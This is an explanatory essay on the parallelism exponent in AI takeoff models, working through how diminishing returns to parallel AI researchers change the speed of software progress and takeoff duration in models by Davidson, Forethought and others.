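# Diminishing returns to parallel AI researchers in takeoff models, and how much the results depend on them

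## What the parallelism exponent measures

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing all of it, or from matching human experts to far surpassing them. A takeoff model uses equations to estimate how long that period would last. The modeller chooses two milestones, specifies what makes AI improve between them, and calculates the time from one to the other, which is called the takeoff duration. The timeline, by contrast, is the date at which a milestone arrives. If a war halted chip production before the first milestone and delayed both milestones by two years, the timeline would be later but the takeoff duration would be the same.

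Most takeoff models centre on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, the improved systems do more of it, and progress may speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. But a thousand times as many researchers would not necessarily make research a thousand times as fast. Most modellers account for the shortfall with the parallelism exponent, written λ (lambda). Multiplying the number of researchers by N then multiplies the effective amount of research labor by N to the power λ.

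### Two kinds of takeoff model

Effective compute drives everything in a compute-centric model. It is the product of physical compute and the software level, A. Physical compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The software level is the quality of AI algorithms, which modellers usually measure by how much compute the algorithms save for a given capability. If developers in 2025 can train a system with a tenth of the FLOP it would have needed in 2020, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020.

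The best-known model of this type is in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess is that the second milestone requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run as the first. At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in that run, uses it to determine the share of tasks AI can do, and then updates software, hardware prices, and spending on training. Automation affects all three, because AI systems help with software and chip research and enlarge the economy that pays for the chips. The median takeoff lasted about three years, with a tenth of the runs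 under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts where Davidson's takeoff ends, at least for AI research. It assumes that AI systems already do all of that research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, and examines whether software improvements alone can keep accelerating. In the report's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

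This example assumes that λ = 1, meaning two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. The assumption matters more here than it would in a compute-centric model, where money and better chips drive progress even if extra researchers add little. Here the chips are fixed, so only the growing AI workforce can drive progress, and the effect of each addition to it depends on λ.

### The research equation

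Both kinds of model describe software progress with some version of the same equation:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate, which is 1% a week if the software level rises by 1% in a week. On the right, R is the research input, the amount of labor (or labor and compute combined) going into research at a given time. The constant c only fixes the units, and a modeller sets it so that today's R gives today's growth rate. The difficulty parameter, β, sets how fast further proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises. At β = 0 they get no harder. At β = 1, with a research staff of constant size, the growth rate halves each time the software level doubles. Some papers write φ for 1 − β.

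Chan and colleagues write the equation as dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where E is effective research labor. Dividing both sides by A gives the version above with c set to 1. The formula, including the exponent λ, comes from growth economics, where it relates the number of researchers to the pace of technological progress. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. In the simplest fully automated model with fixed compute, progress accelerates if r exceeds 1.

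The table isolates the effect of λ by holding A fixed and changing only the number of researchers. Each entry is the factor by which the pace of progress rises.

| Researchers multiplied by | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 316 | 3,162 | 100,000 |

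The columns differ little for a single doubling, so a λ of 0.5 or 0.7 would give much the same answer about whether a company should double its workforce. At a thousandfold increase, the outer columns differ by a factor of more than 100. The low end of Chan and colleagues' workforce estimate implies about a thousandfold increase, and the high end is closer to the bottom row.

Forethought put the doubling time of AI software efficiency at about six months. With 1,000 times as many researchers, the next doubling would take 23 days at λ = 0.3, a day and a half at λ = 0.7, and a little over four hours at λ = 1. Forethought's own rough estimate of the doubling time just after full automation is a month or two, which is slower than any of these. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question,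 which is a reason to distrust the lower rows of the table in every column.

Davidson explains in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report that ten researchers make more progress in ten years than 100 researchers make in one, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". Both teams put in 100 researcher-years. If ideas get no harder along the way, the equation implies that the small team makes 10^(1−λ) times as much progress as the large one. That is about 2 times as much at λ = 0.7, 3 times at λ = 0.5 and 5 times at λ = 0.3, while at λ = 1 the teams make equal progress.

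The same comparison shows why serial speed needs separate treatment. Serial speed is how fast each researcher works, as distinct from how many work at once. If ten researchers think, code and run experiments ten times as fast, research goes ten times as fast whatever λ is. A commenter on the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, made this point with an example in which coding takes up half of the research cycle and an AI system automates it. The same people then work twice as fast, with no added researchers. A modeller who enters this as a doubling of R, with λ at 0.7, gets a speedup factor of 1.62 instead of the correct 2.

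In several models, λ is confusingly called the "parallelization penalty". A "penalty of 0.7" usually means an exponent of 0.7, so a smaller number is a harsher penalty. The LessWrong review, for instance, describes lowering the setting from 0.7 to 0.1 as increasing the penalty. At 0.1, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 7%. A reader who thought "a penalty of 0.7" meant a loss of 0.7, and therefore an exponent of 0.3, would expect multiplying the workforce by 1,000 to speed up research by a factor of 8, when the modeller meant 126.

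### Why the exponent may lie below 1

People working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Suppose two AI companies each spend a month finding out whether a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) saves compute, and neither publishes. The field gets one month's worth of knowledge from two months of research. The LessWrong review argues that AI is especially prone to this, since a technology that is both lucrative and important to national security draws many rivals into the same race. A commenter replied that secretive competitors are normal in research and development, which seems right. Duplication is a good reason to put λ below 1, but it justifies a lower λ for AI than for other industries only if AI firms duplicate more work, and the reviewer conceded that neither the profits nor the security stakes are unique to AI.

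Coordination takes time too. Suppose ten people are preparing one large training run, and each has a change to the training recipe that helped when tested alone. Changes can interfere with one another, so someone has to check the combinations. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and 100 changes from a team of 100 make 4,950. No real team tests them all. Teams hold meetings, appoint people to decide what goes in, and leave out some useful changes, all of which reduces what the extra staff contribute. AI researchers might lose less to coordination than people do. Another commenter on the review noted that AI systems can share weights and pass on what they know almost instantly, which would make a large group of them more like one giant researcher than a crowd. If so, a λ fitted to human research would be too low for them, though the commenter didn't estimate by how much.

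Some research steps also cannot start until earlier ones finish. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and a team that wants to study how the finished model responds to further training has to wait for it. If a project needs three months of training and then three months of analysis that splits perfectly among any number of people, doubling the staff cuts the total from six months to four and a half, but multiplying the staff by 1,000 still leaves slightly more than three. Researchers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much this can help. Modellers also disagree about where to include the delay. Forethought treats months-long training as a separate obstacle, outside the research equation. In a model that does this, also lowering λ for the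 same delay would count it twice.

The equation allows λ to exceed 1, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive on balance. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, an average of central estimates for three subfields of AI research, in a worked example. They caution that data from these years mix the effects of research and fast-growing compute, which can make the returns to research look higher than they are.

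### What the exponent leaves out

"Diminishing returns" can refer to λ or to β, which are easily confused. λ describes how the pace of research depends on the number of people working at once, while β describes how much harder progress becomes as discoveries accumulate. If a laboratory doubles its staff and its pace immediately rises by 41%, λ is 0.5, and the field is no harder than before. If the laboratory keeps the same staff for ten years and slows down because the easy improvements are gone, the slowdown reflects β. Spreading the same work over more years with fewer people at a time reduces the loss from λ but not from β, since the easy ideas run out either way. Steady progress in chips, farming and drug development has required more and more researchers over the decades, but that record alone can't separate the two parameters. A field can need eight times the staff to hold its pace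 because ideas have become eight times as hard to find and λ is 1, or because they have become twice as hard to find and λ is a third.

A shortage of experiment compute produces a similar-looking loss. If a laboratory doubles its researchers but not its chips, each researcher has half as many chips for experiments, so output rises by less than double even if nobody duplicates work. One way to separate the effects is to imagine that the chips double along with the staff, and attribute any remaining loss to λ. Some modellers build this into the equation by letting R stand for labor and compute together, and Forethought discusses limited experiment compute as a separate obstacle. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation for simplicity. If a modeller omits compute and estimates λ from laboratories that were short of it, the estimate will partly reflect the shortage and be too low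 as a measure of parallel work.

The quality of added researchers affects how R should be counted. A company that doubles its headcount by hiring less able people has not doubled its research input, and a careful modeller would enter the increase as, say, 1.5 before applying any exponent. Human fields face this problem as they grow. Forethought note that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of AI software research, and that the vast majority do not work on the most advanced systems. Copies of one AI system do not get worse as their number rises, so automation may largely remove this loss. But AI researchers are harder to count in another way. Early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would count as only a few thousand experts. Chan and colleagues also point out that even an extremely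 large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. For problems where this is true, the mistake is treating ability and headcount as interchangeable in R, which no choice of λ can correct.

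## How the exponent changes the threshold and the speed of acceleration

At a fixed software level, the exponent λ alone determines how much a larger workforce speeds up research. Once AI systems do all of the research, the software level soon rises, and each improvement enlarges the workforce again. So λ affects both how fast progress is just after automation and whether it then speeds up or slows down.

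### The fully automated case

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the software level A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so the research input R rises in proportion to A. Putting a multiple of A in place of R in the research equation gives

growth rate of A = g0 · A^(λ−β)

Here A is normalized to 1 at full automation, and g0 is the growth rate at that moment. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding improvements divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at the same percentage rate if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, the condition for acceleration is r > 1.

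Chan and colleagues reach this condition by the same substitution, as do Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. Shah and colleagues point out that the model is too optimistic in ignoring the compute that experiments need, and too cautious in assuming that the stock of chips never grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same equation but writes r for 1 + λ − β, so an r of 1.2 in his paper means that λ is 0.2 larger than β, not that λ/β is 1.2.

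Before full automation the loop is weaker, because people still do part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much weaker. To sustain an acceleration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper puts the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents came out, though it has been rising lately.

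To find how long A takes to grow by a factor of M, one adds up the time that each small improvement takes. The result is

time = (1 − M^(−(λ−β))) / (g0 · (λ−β))

or ln M / g0 when λ = β. The natural unit is 1/g0, the time in which software would improve by a factor of about 2.7 if its growth rate stayed at g0. If λ is larger than β, the total never exceeds 1/(g0 · (λ−β)), however large M is, so the equation predicts infinitely good software by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. Modellers use the equation for the stretch before some limit takes over.

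It therefore makes sense to consider a finite improvement, such as ten doublings of A (a factor of 1,024). That much improvement is probably possible, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as humans do, a gap of nearly 17 doublings.

The threshold is r = 1 only if R rises in proportion to A. This is straightforward if A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs, but the existing estimates of r for AI use the compute needed to train a system, and Chan and colleagues call the proportionality "potentially questionable" in that case. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an argument, based on the best balance between model size and training data, that training has to become four times as efficient before a system of given ability needs half as much compute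 to run. R would then grow with the square root of A, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. But developers can instead use better training to make systems smarter. If the gain in ability is worth more than a proportional increase in the number of AI researchers, the threshold falls below 1.

### Two ways to lower the exponent

A modeller who lowers λ can either leave β alone or lower it in proportion, which keeps r = λ/β the same. The table gives the time for ten doublings of A, in units of 1/g0, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 as the baseline.

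| λ | r if β stays at 0.5 | Ten doublings if β stays at 0.5 | β if r stays at 2 | Ten doublings if r stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.94 | 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.75 | 0.35 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.93 | 0.25 | 3.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.15 | 4.31 |

The starting pace is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the feedback loop. With β held at 0.5, lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 makes the ten doublings take almost eight times as long. Progress also slows down instead of accelerating, because each doubling takes 115% as long as the one before, compared with 71% at λ = 1. With r held at 2, the same change in λ makes the ten doublings take only 2.2 times as long, and progress accelerates in every row.

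This is because λ − β equals λ · (1 − 1/r). If r is fixed, lowering λ shrinks this quantity but doesn't change its sign. A lower λ therefore weakens acceleration above the threshold and deceleration below it, so progress below the threshold is faster. Shah and colleagues cite an r of 0.83 for computer chess from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). At that r, ten doublings take 15.3 units of time at λ = 1 but only 8.6 at λ = 0.3, because the lower λ comes with a lower β and good ideas run out more slowly.

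The same thing happens in Chan and colleagues' worked example, where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, or 8.5 doublings.

If λ were halved and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall to 0.69 and progress would slow from the start. If β were halved too, r would stay at 1.39 and progress would still become ten times as fast, but only after about 32 months and 17 doublings. That is roughly the whole gap that MacAskill and Moorhouse see between language models and human learning. So even if r stays the same when λ is lower, software may reach its limits before progress gets very fast.

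### Why r is usually the number to keep fixed

Modellers estimate λ and β from the past, when people did the research. Suppose that research input and technology have both grown at steady rates for decades. The research equation can hold all that time only if the gain from added researchers, which is λ times the growth rate of R, exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which is β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

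r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

and a modeller can calculate r without knowing λ. If software improves by 30% a year while research input grows by 20%, r is 1.5. Someone who believes that λ is 1 must conclude that β is 0.67, and someone who believes that λ is 0.5 must conclude that β is 0.33. If added researchers contributed little, the field can't have been getting harder very quickly, or progress would have slowed.

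MacAskill and Moorhouse make this adjustment for technology in the economy as a whole. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1, assuming λ = 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think λ = 3/4 is more realistic and pair it with a β of 2.4, close to the 2.3 that would exactly cancel the change in λ. The steady growth rate barely changes. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.29% a year with the first pair of values and 1.25% with the second.

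They then estimate that research effort would have to grow by a factor of about 600 to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Research effort first jumps by a factor of 10^(1/λ), or 21.5, which immediately makes progress ten times as fast. It then grows by 40% a year for ten years, a further factor of 29, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. This second factor depends only on r, but the first depends on λ and would be 10 at λ = 1, 100 at λ = 0.5 and about 2,150 at λ = 0.3. The total required would then be roughly 290, 2,900 or 62,000 times today's research effort.

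All three are well below the ten-million-fold growth in AI research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse call a conservative estimate for the decade after AI matches human researchers. Their conclusion that a century of progress could fit into a decade would therefore still hold with a much lower λ, if the equation still applies to growth this large.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, models software the same way. It treats estimates of r as the most reliable, so it takes r = 1.25 and λ = 0.4 as given and divides λ by r to get a difficulty parameter of 0.32. Anyone who reran the model with a different λ but kept 0.32 would unintentionally change r.

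US data from 1948 to 2014 are too limited to estimate λ precisely on its own. The number of researchers and the productivity of the economy rose together so closely that, by Erdil and colleagues' calculation, the 67 yearly observations are worth only about three for telling λ and β apart. Their best fit has λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Their estimate of r is much tighter once they exclude negative values of λ, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056. They also warn that the data are too weak to rule out λ = 0, which would mean that researchers have no effect on productivity. The precise estimate of r therefore depends on assuming that research effort matters, which seems a safe assumption.

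### When a lower exponent does move the threshold

λ cancels out of the estimate of r only when growth is steady. Otherwise, the growth rate of A changes at a percentage rate equal to λ times the growth rate of R minus β times the growth rate of A. Suppose again that research input grows by 20% a year and software by 30%. Dividing the two growth rates would give an r of 1.5 at any λ. But if the software growth rate falls by a twentieth each year, solving for β gives an r of 1.2 at λ = 1, 1.0 at λ = 0.5 and 0.82 at λ = 0.3, so a low enough λ puts r below the threshold. If the software growth rate instead rises by a twentieth each year, r is 2, 3 or 9 at those same values, and a lower λ makes an explosion look more likely.

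Erdil and colleagues warn that this shortcut can mislead when λ is small, partly because a low λ makes a field slow to settle into steady growth. If research input grows by 20% a year, half of any departure from the steady path disappears in three and a half years at λ = 1, but in nearly 12 years at λ = 0.3. A ten-year record of AI research could easily be too short for the shortcut to be reliable.

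Mismeasured inputs can also distort estimates of r. In a new field, the number of people working on the best systems can grow much faster than the number working on the subject in general, because it starts from a lower base. If the first number grows by 40% a year and the second by 20%, the choice between them changes r by a factor of 2. Leaving out an input, such as the fast-growing compute behind recent AI progress, causes a similar error. Holding r fixed while varying λ does not correct these errors.

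AI researchers may also differ from the people in the data. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent loss from parallel work comes from declining average ability, since the most able people went into research first. Average ability does not decline as copies of an AI system are added. If this removes half of the gap between λ = 3/4 and λ = 1, λ rises to 0.875. Ideas are no harder to find, so β stays the same and r rises by a sixth.

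The change could also go the other way. Suppose human research had λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so that r was 1.4. If thousands of copies of one AI system tended to have the same ideas, and this lowered λ to 0.3, r would fall to 0.6. Whether to keep r or β fixed therefore depends on the reason for changing λ. Someone who doubts the estimate of λ for human research should keep r fixed and let β adjust. Someone who expects AI researchers to work together better or worse than people did should keep β fixed, in which case r changes and could cross the threshold.

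### The initial speed-up

The analysis so far has taken the starting pace g0 as given. But if automation multiplies the research workforce by N, progress immediately becomes N^λ times as fast. Keeping r fixed does not limit this initial speed-up, because N^λ does not depend on β.

The next table combines the initial speed-up with the feedback loop. It assumes r = 2, a thousandfold increase in researchers, and software that improved threefold a year before automation. At that pace, ten doublings would have taken 6.3 years. The last column shows how long ten doublings take if the workforce jumps a thousandfold but then stops growing, so the AI researchers never benefit from their own improvements.

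| λ | Initial speed-up | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with no further growth in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 180 days | 510 days |
| 0.5 | 32 | 35 days | 196 days |
| 0.7 | 126 | 7 days | 78 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 days | 21 days |

With the feedback loop running, the ten doublings take 280 times as long at λ = 0.3 as at λ = 1. The smaller initial speed-up accounts for a factor of 126, and the slower acceleration from the feedback loop accounts for a factor of 2.2. So λ affects the length of a takeoff mainly through the initial speed-up.

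A large initial speed-up can make progress fast for years even when r is below 1, the threshold between acceleration and deceleration. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, r is 0.6, so progress slows from the first day, but ten doublings still take only 1.7 years instead of 6.3. The pace would stay above its old level for about four years, and by then software would have improved more than 30,000-fold.

The inputs are only illustrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, while Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year. Replacing threefold with the slower rate changes the 180 days to about 210, and replacing it with the faster rate changes them to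 about 110. The other rows change in the same proportion. The size of the workforce matters more than this rate. With 100,000 times as many researchers, ten doublings take 45 days at λ = 0.3 and nine minutes at λ = 1.

Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out the initial speed-up. It starts from today's doubling time, even though they expect an AI workforce at least hundreds of times larger than the human one. This is why it gives 17 months for fewer doublings than the table covers, despite using a higher λ.

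The 0.6 days at λ = 1 is a sign that the model leaves too much out. The first doubling would take less than five hours and the tenth about 12 minutes. In those 12 minutes, AI researchers would have to think of improvements, test them and start running on the improved software. The equation allows this because it doesn't account for experiments, training runs or the delay between finding an improvement and using it.

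Ord shows that if the generation time (the time for one trip around the feedback loop) can't fall below some minimum, software can't become infinitely good in finite time, however large each improvement is. Improvements that need a new three-month training run set such a minimum. When λ is 0.5 or higher, all ten doublings would finish before one such run did. The right-hand column shows the extreme case in which every improvement has to wait, where λ = 1 gives 21 days instead of 15 hours. Even that seems too fast, because it still allows no time for the research itself beyond what λ and β account for.

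Forethought's rough estimate of the doubling time just after full automation implies an initial speed-up of only 3 to 6 times. A thousandfold increase in the workforce would produce a speed-up that small only if λ were between 0.16 and 0.26. A modeller can get that result by choosing such a low λ, or by keeping a higher λ and adding the missing limits, such as a fixed delay, separately. The choice matters if the workforce keeps growing, because each doubling of researchers gives the same proportional gain in speed under a constant λ but a shrinking gain under a fixed delay.

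Following a suggestion from the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose in a footnote that a growing workforce takes on the most easily divided tasks first, so the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. They set the curve so that the first added researchers contribute as much as they would at λ = 3/4. Ten million times as many researchers then make progress only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A constant exponent of 3/4 would make it about 180,000 times as fast.

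## The Full Takeoff Model: one penalty on hardware and software research

The calculations above begin once AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model also covers the earlier years, when people still do much of the work, developers buy more chips every year and the chips keep getting better. It uses a single λ for research on AI software and AI hardware. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, wrote the code. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an online version, the "playground", in which anyone can change a parameter and rerun the model.

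### Crossing the gap

Takeoff in this model means crossing the 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. That size is Davidson's best guess, but the evidence is thin, and he finds anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggest a gap of only about 100-fold.

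Both milestones refer to what AI could "readily" automate, meaning that organizations would profit from having AI do the task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* adds that there must be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

λ directly affects only two of the three things that close the gap, software and chips, because spending more on the largest training run requires no research. In Davidson's simple version of the calculation, one of the four factors of ten comes just from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's AI chips.

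That simple version, with no help from AI, gives a takeoff of about eight years. The simulation adds details that the simple version omits, including λ, and these lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. Letting AI do part of the research and enlarge the economy then shortens it to about five years, the result for Davidson's best-guess settings. The median of about three years comes from 10,000 runs with randomly chosen settings. In those runs, the gap is typically smaller and AI research can be easier to automate than other work.

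### Where λ enters

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines labor, capital and effective compute, and accounts for how many tasks AI can do. Software research uses physical compute for experiments in place of capital. The output of each research function is the research input, R.

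A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* quotes the playground's explanation of what happens next. The model raises R to the power λ and adds the result to a running total, S. A separate returns parameter, written n here, sets how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of S. In symbols,

yearly increase in S = R^λ

A = S^n

Davidson's best guess for n is about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware. Combining the two lines gives

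growth rate of A = n · R^λ · A^(−1/n)

which is the research equation with β = 1/n. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are therefore λ times n. Lowering λ while leaving n alone lowers r in the same proportion, for hardware and software at once.

Davidson's 1.25 is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research spending, with no exponent. When research grows steadily, that ratio equals r, whatever λ is. But if the simulation applies the same 1.25 after raising research input to the power 0.7, r for software is only 0.875, too low for software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks such an acceleration is more likely than not, which is hard to reconcile with that value. Keeping r at 1.25 with λ = 0.7 would require raising n to about 1.8.

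The next table shows how much holding n fixed matters. It assumes that AI does none of the research and that research input grows at the rates Davidson expects after investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential (25% a year for software and 17% for hardware). The entries are the doubling times that progress would eventually settle at.

| λ | Software | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
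| 0.7 | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.3 | 7.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 8.2 years |

Hardware would take many years to reach these rates, because the running total includes decades of research that grew more slowly. Even without an exponent, Davidson expects FLOP per dollar to double only about every three years at first.

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the past. Davidson assumes that before the wake-up, software research grows by about 20% a year and software doubles every 2.5 years. If λ were 0.1 and n were 1.25, research growing at that rate would eventually double software only every 28 years. With λ at 0.1, n would have to be about 14 to match the assumed doubling time of 2.5 years. Lowering λ alone, as a user of the playground does, makes research less productive in the past as well as in the future.

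### Partial automation

AI enters research gradually in this model. If AI can do half of the tasks in a research project, the staff can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. The gain is larger if AI also does far more on its half than people did, but the tasks left to people limit how much this helps. For the whole economy, Davidson's best guess is that automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3, depending on how many AI systems are running. He applies the same logic to research, where λ then reduces the gain. If the formula carries over unchanged, it gives these results.

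| Research tasks automated | Gain in research input | Gain in pace at λ = 0.7 | At λ = 0.3 | At λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 2 times | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.07 to 1.2 | 1.02 to 1.07 |
| 50% | 2 to 8 times | 1.6 to 4.3 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.07 to 1.2 |
| 75% | 4 to 64 times | 2.6 to 18 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.15 to 1.5 |

These gains are far smaller than the thousandfold increases that follow full automation, so λ matters less here. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the pace by about a quarter when AI doubles research input, and by 94% when AI multiplies it by 1,000. This is one reason λ shifts Davidson's results by years, while in the fully automated case it changed the time for ten doublings of software by a factor of 280.

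λ applies to human hiring too. If hiring doubles research input and AI doubles it again, input rises fourfold, and at λ = 0.7 the pace rises by a factor of 2.6.

Once AI does all cognitive tasks, better chips and better software both increase the number of AI researchers. If spending on chips stays constant and there are no equipment shortages or delays, each 1% of growth in research input eventually produces growth of 5λ% in FLOP per dollar and 1.25λ% in software. Research input grows with both, so progress accelerates if 6.25λ is greater than 1, which means a λ above 0.16. Progress therefore accelerates at every value from 0.3 to 1, but at 0.1 it slows down unless spending keeps rising.

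Davidson also expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, partly because the first doubling of software after full automation would take a month or less. He thinks software was already doubling about once a year, so the pace would have to rise about 12-fold. That would take 35 times as much research input at λ = 0.7, about 4,000 times as much at λ = 0.3, and 62 billion times as much at λ = 0.1.

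Davidson's best-guess settings would leave enough compute to run about 10 trillion AI workers at that point, compared with tens of thousands of people working on the most advanced software. If a fifth of the AI workers did software research, roughly the model's cap, they would outnumber 30,000 people by a factor of about 67 million. That is plenty at λ = 0.3 but not at 0.1, where the pace would rise only sixfold and the first doubling would take two months. The calculation assumes enough compute for experiments, and Davidson says a shortage could slow progress.

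### The choice of 0.7

Davidson's best guess for λ is 0.7. In the 10,000 random runs, he drew each parameter from a range between a "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" value, which makes it faster. Half of the probability lay on each side of the best guess, so about half of the runs used a λ below 0.7. He redrew settings that implied AI could already automate a noticeable share of the economy, which shifted that proportion slightly.

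In the LessWrong review, Trent Kannegieter argues that 0.7 is too high. The playground's note on the parameter cites a 2020 paper by Tamay Besiroglu on machine learning research. Kannegieter says the cited page mentions an estimate of about 0.2 by the economists Sequeira and Neves, and that Besiroglu's own estimates are lower, between 0.02 and 0.13. At Besiroglu's estimates, doubling research input would speed up research by between 1% and 9%.

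Kannegieter adds that a boom brings in investors who know little about the technology and fund projects with no chance of success. A commenter accepts that AI may be more hyped than anything before it and that money will therefore be spent less efficiently than usual, but he doesn't expect this to change the outcome much. He says that if it changed the model's results wildly, that would be a reason to doubt the model.

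Davidson replied that Kannegieter might be right about the parameter, but gave three reasons why he thought the argument was weaker than it looked. One was that spending more on a popular field raises pay, so doubling the budget doesn't double the staff. If pay rises by 20%, a doubled budget buys only 1.67 times as many researchers. With a true λ of 0.7, research then goes 1.43 times as fast, and an economist who compared progress with spending would estimate λ at about 0.52. Davidson had often chosen his growth rates for investment by thinking about how fast the number of people could grow, so using a λ estimated from spending would deduct for pay rises that his inputs already excluded.

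Another is the decline in average ability as a field expands, which doesn't affect copies of an AI system. Like Ekerdt and Wu's finding, this is a reason to use a higher λ for AI than for people, but the model uses one λ throughout.

His remaining reason was that developers can choose to run fewer AI copies at a higher speed. Suppose they have enough compute for 1,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at ten times that speed. At λ = 0.7, the 1,000 copies do research 126 times as fast as one researcher at human speed, and the 100 faster copies do it about 250 times as fast. At λ = 0.1, the figures are 2 and 16. The lower λ is, the more developers gain by switching to speed, so a very low λ would slow progress while people do the research and then allow a larger jump when AI takes over. The playground's λ can't produce that jump, because it applies to all research output, however fast the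 researchers work.

Kannegieter agreed that these factors mattered, but argued that even if each company's AI systems worked together like one giant researcher, Microsoft's and Google's would still duplicate each other's work. That supports a λ below 1, but two companies duplicating everything would only halve the value of their research. A λ near 0.1 requires losses that keep increasing as research grows, and rivalry between a fixed number of companies doesn't produce such losses.

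### How far the results move

Davidson and Epoch AI tested each parameter by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others at their best-guess values. λ had the third-largest effect on takeoff speed. Only the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the size of the gap mattered more. The returns to software research came fourth, perhaps because they affect only software, while λ affects both software and hardware.

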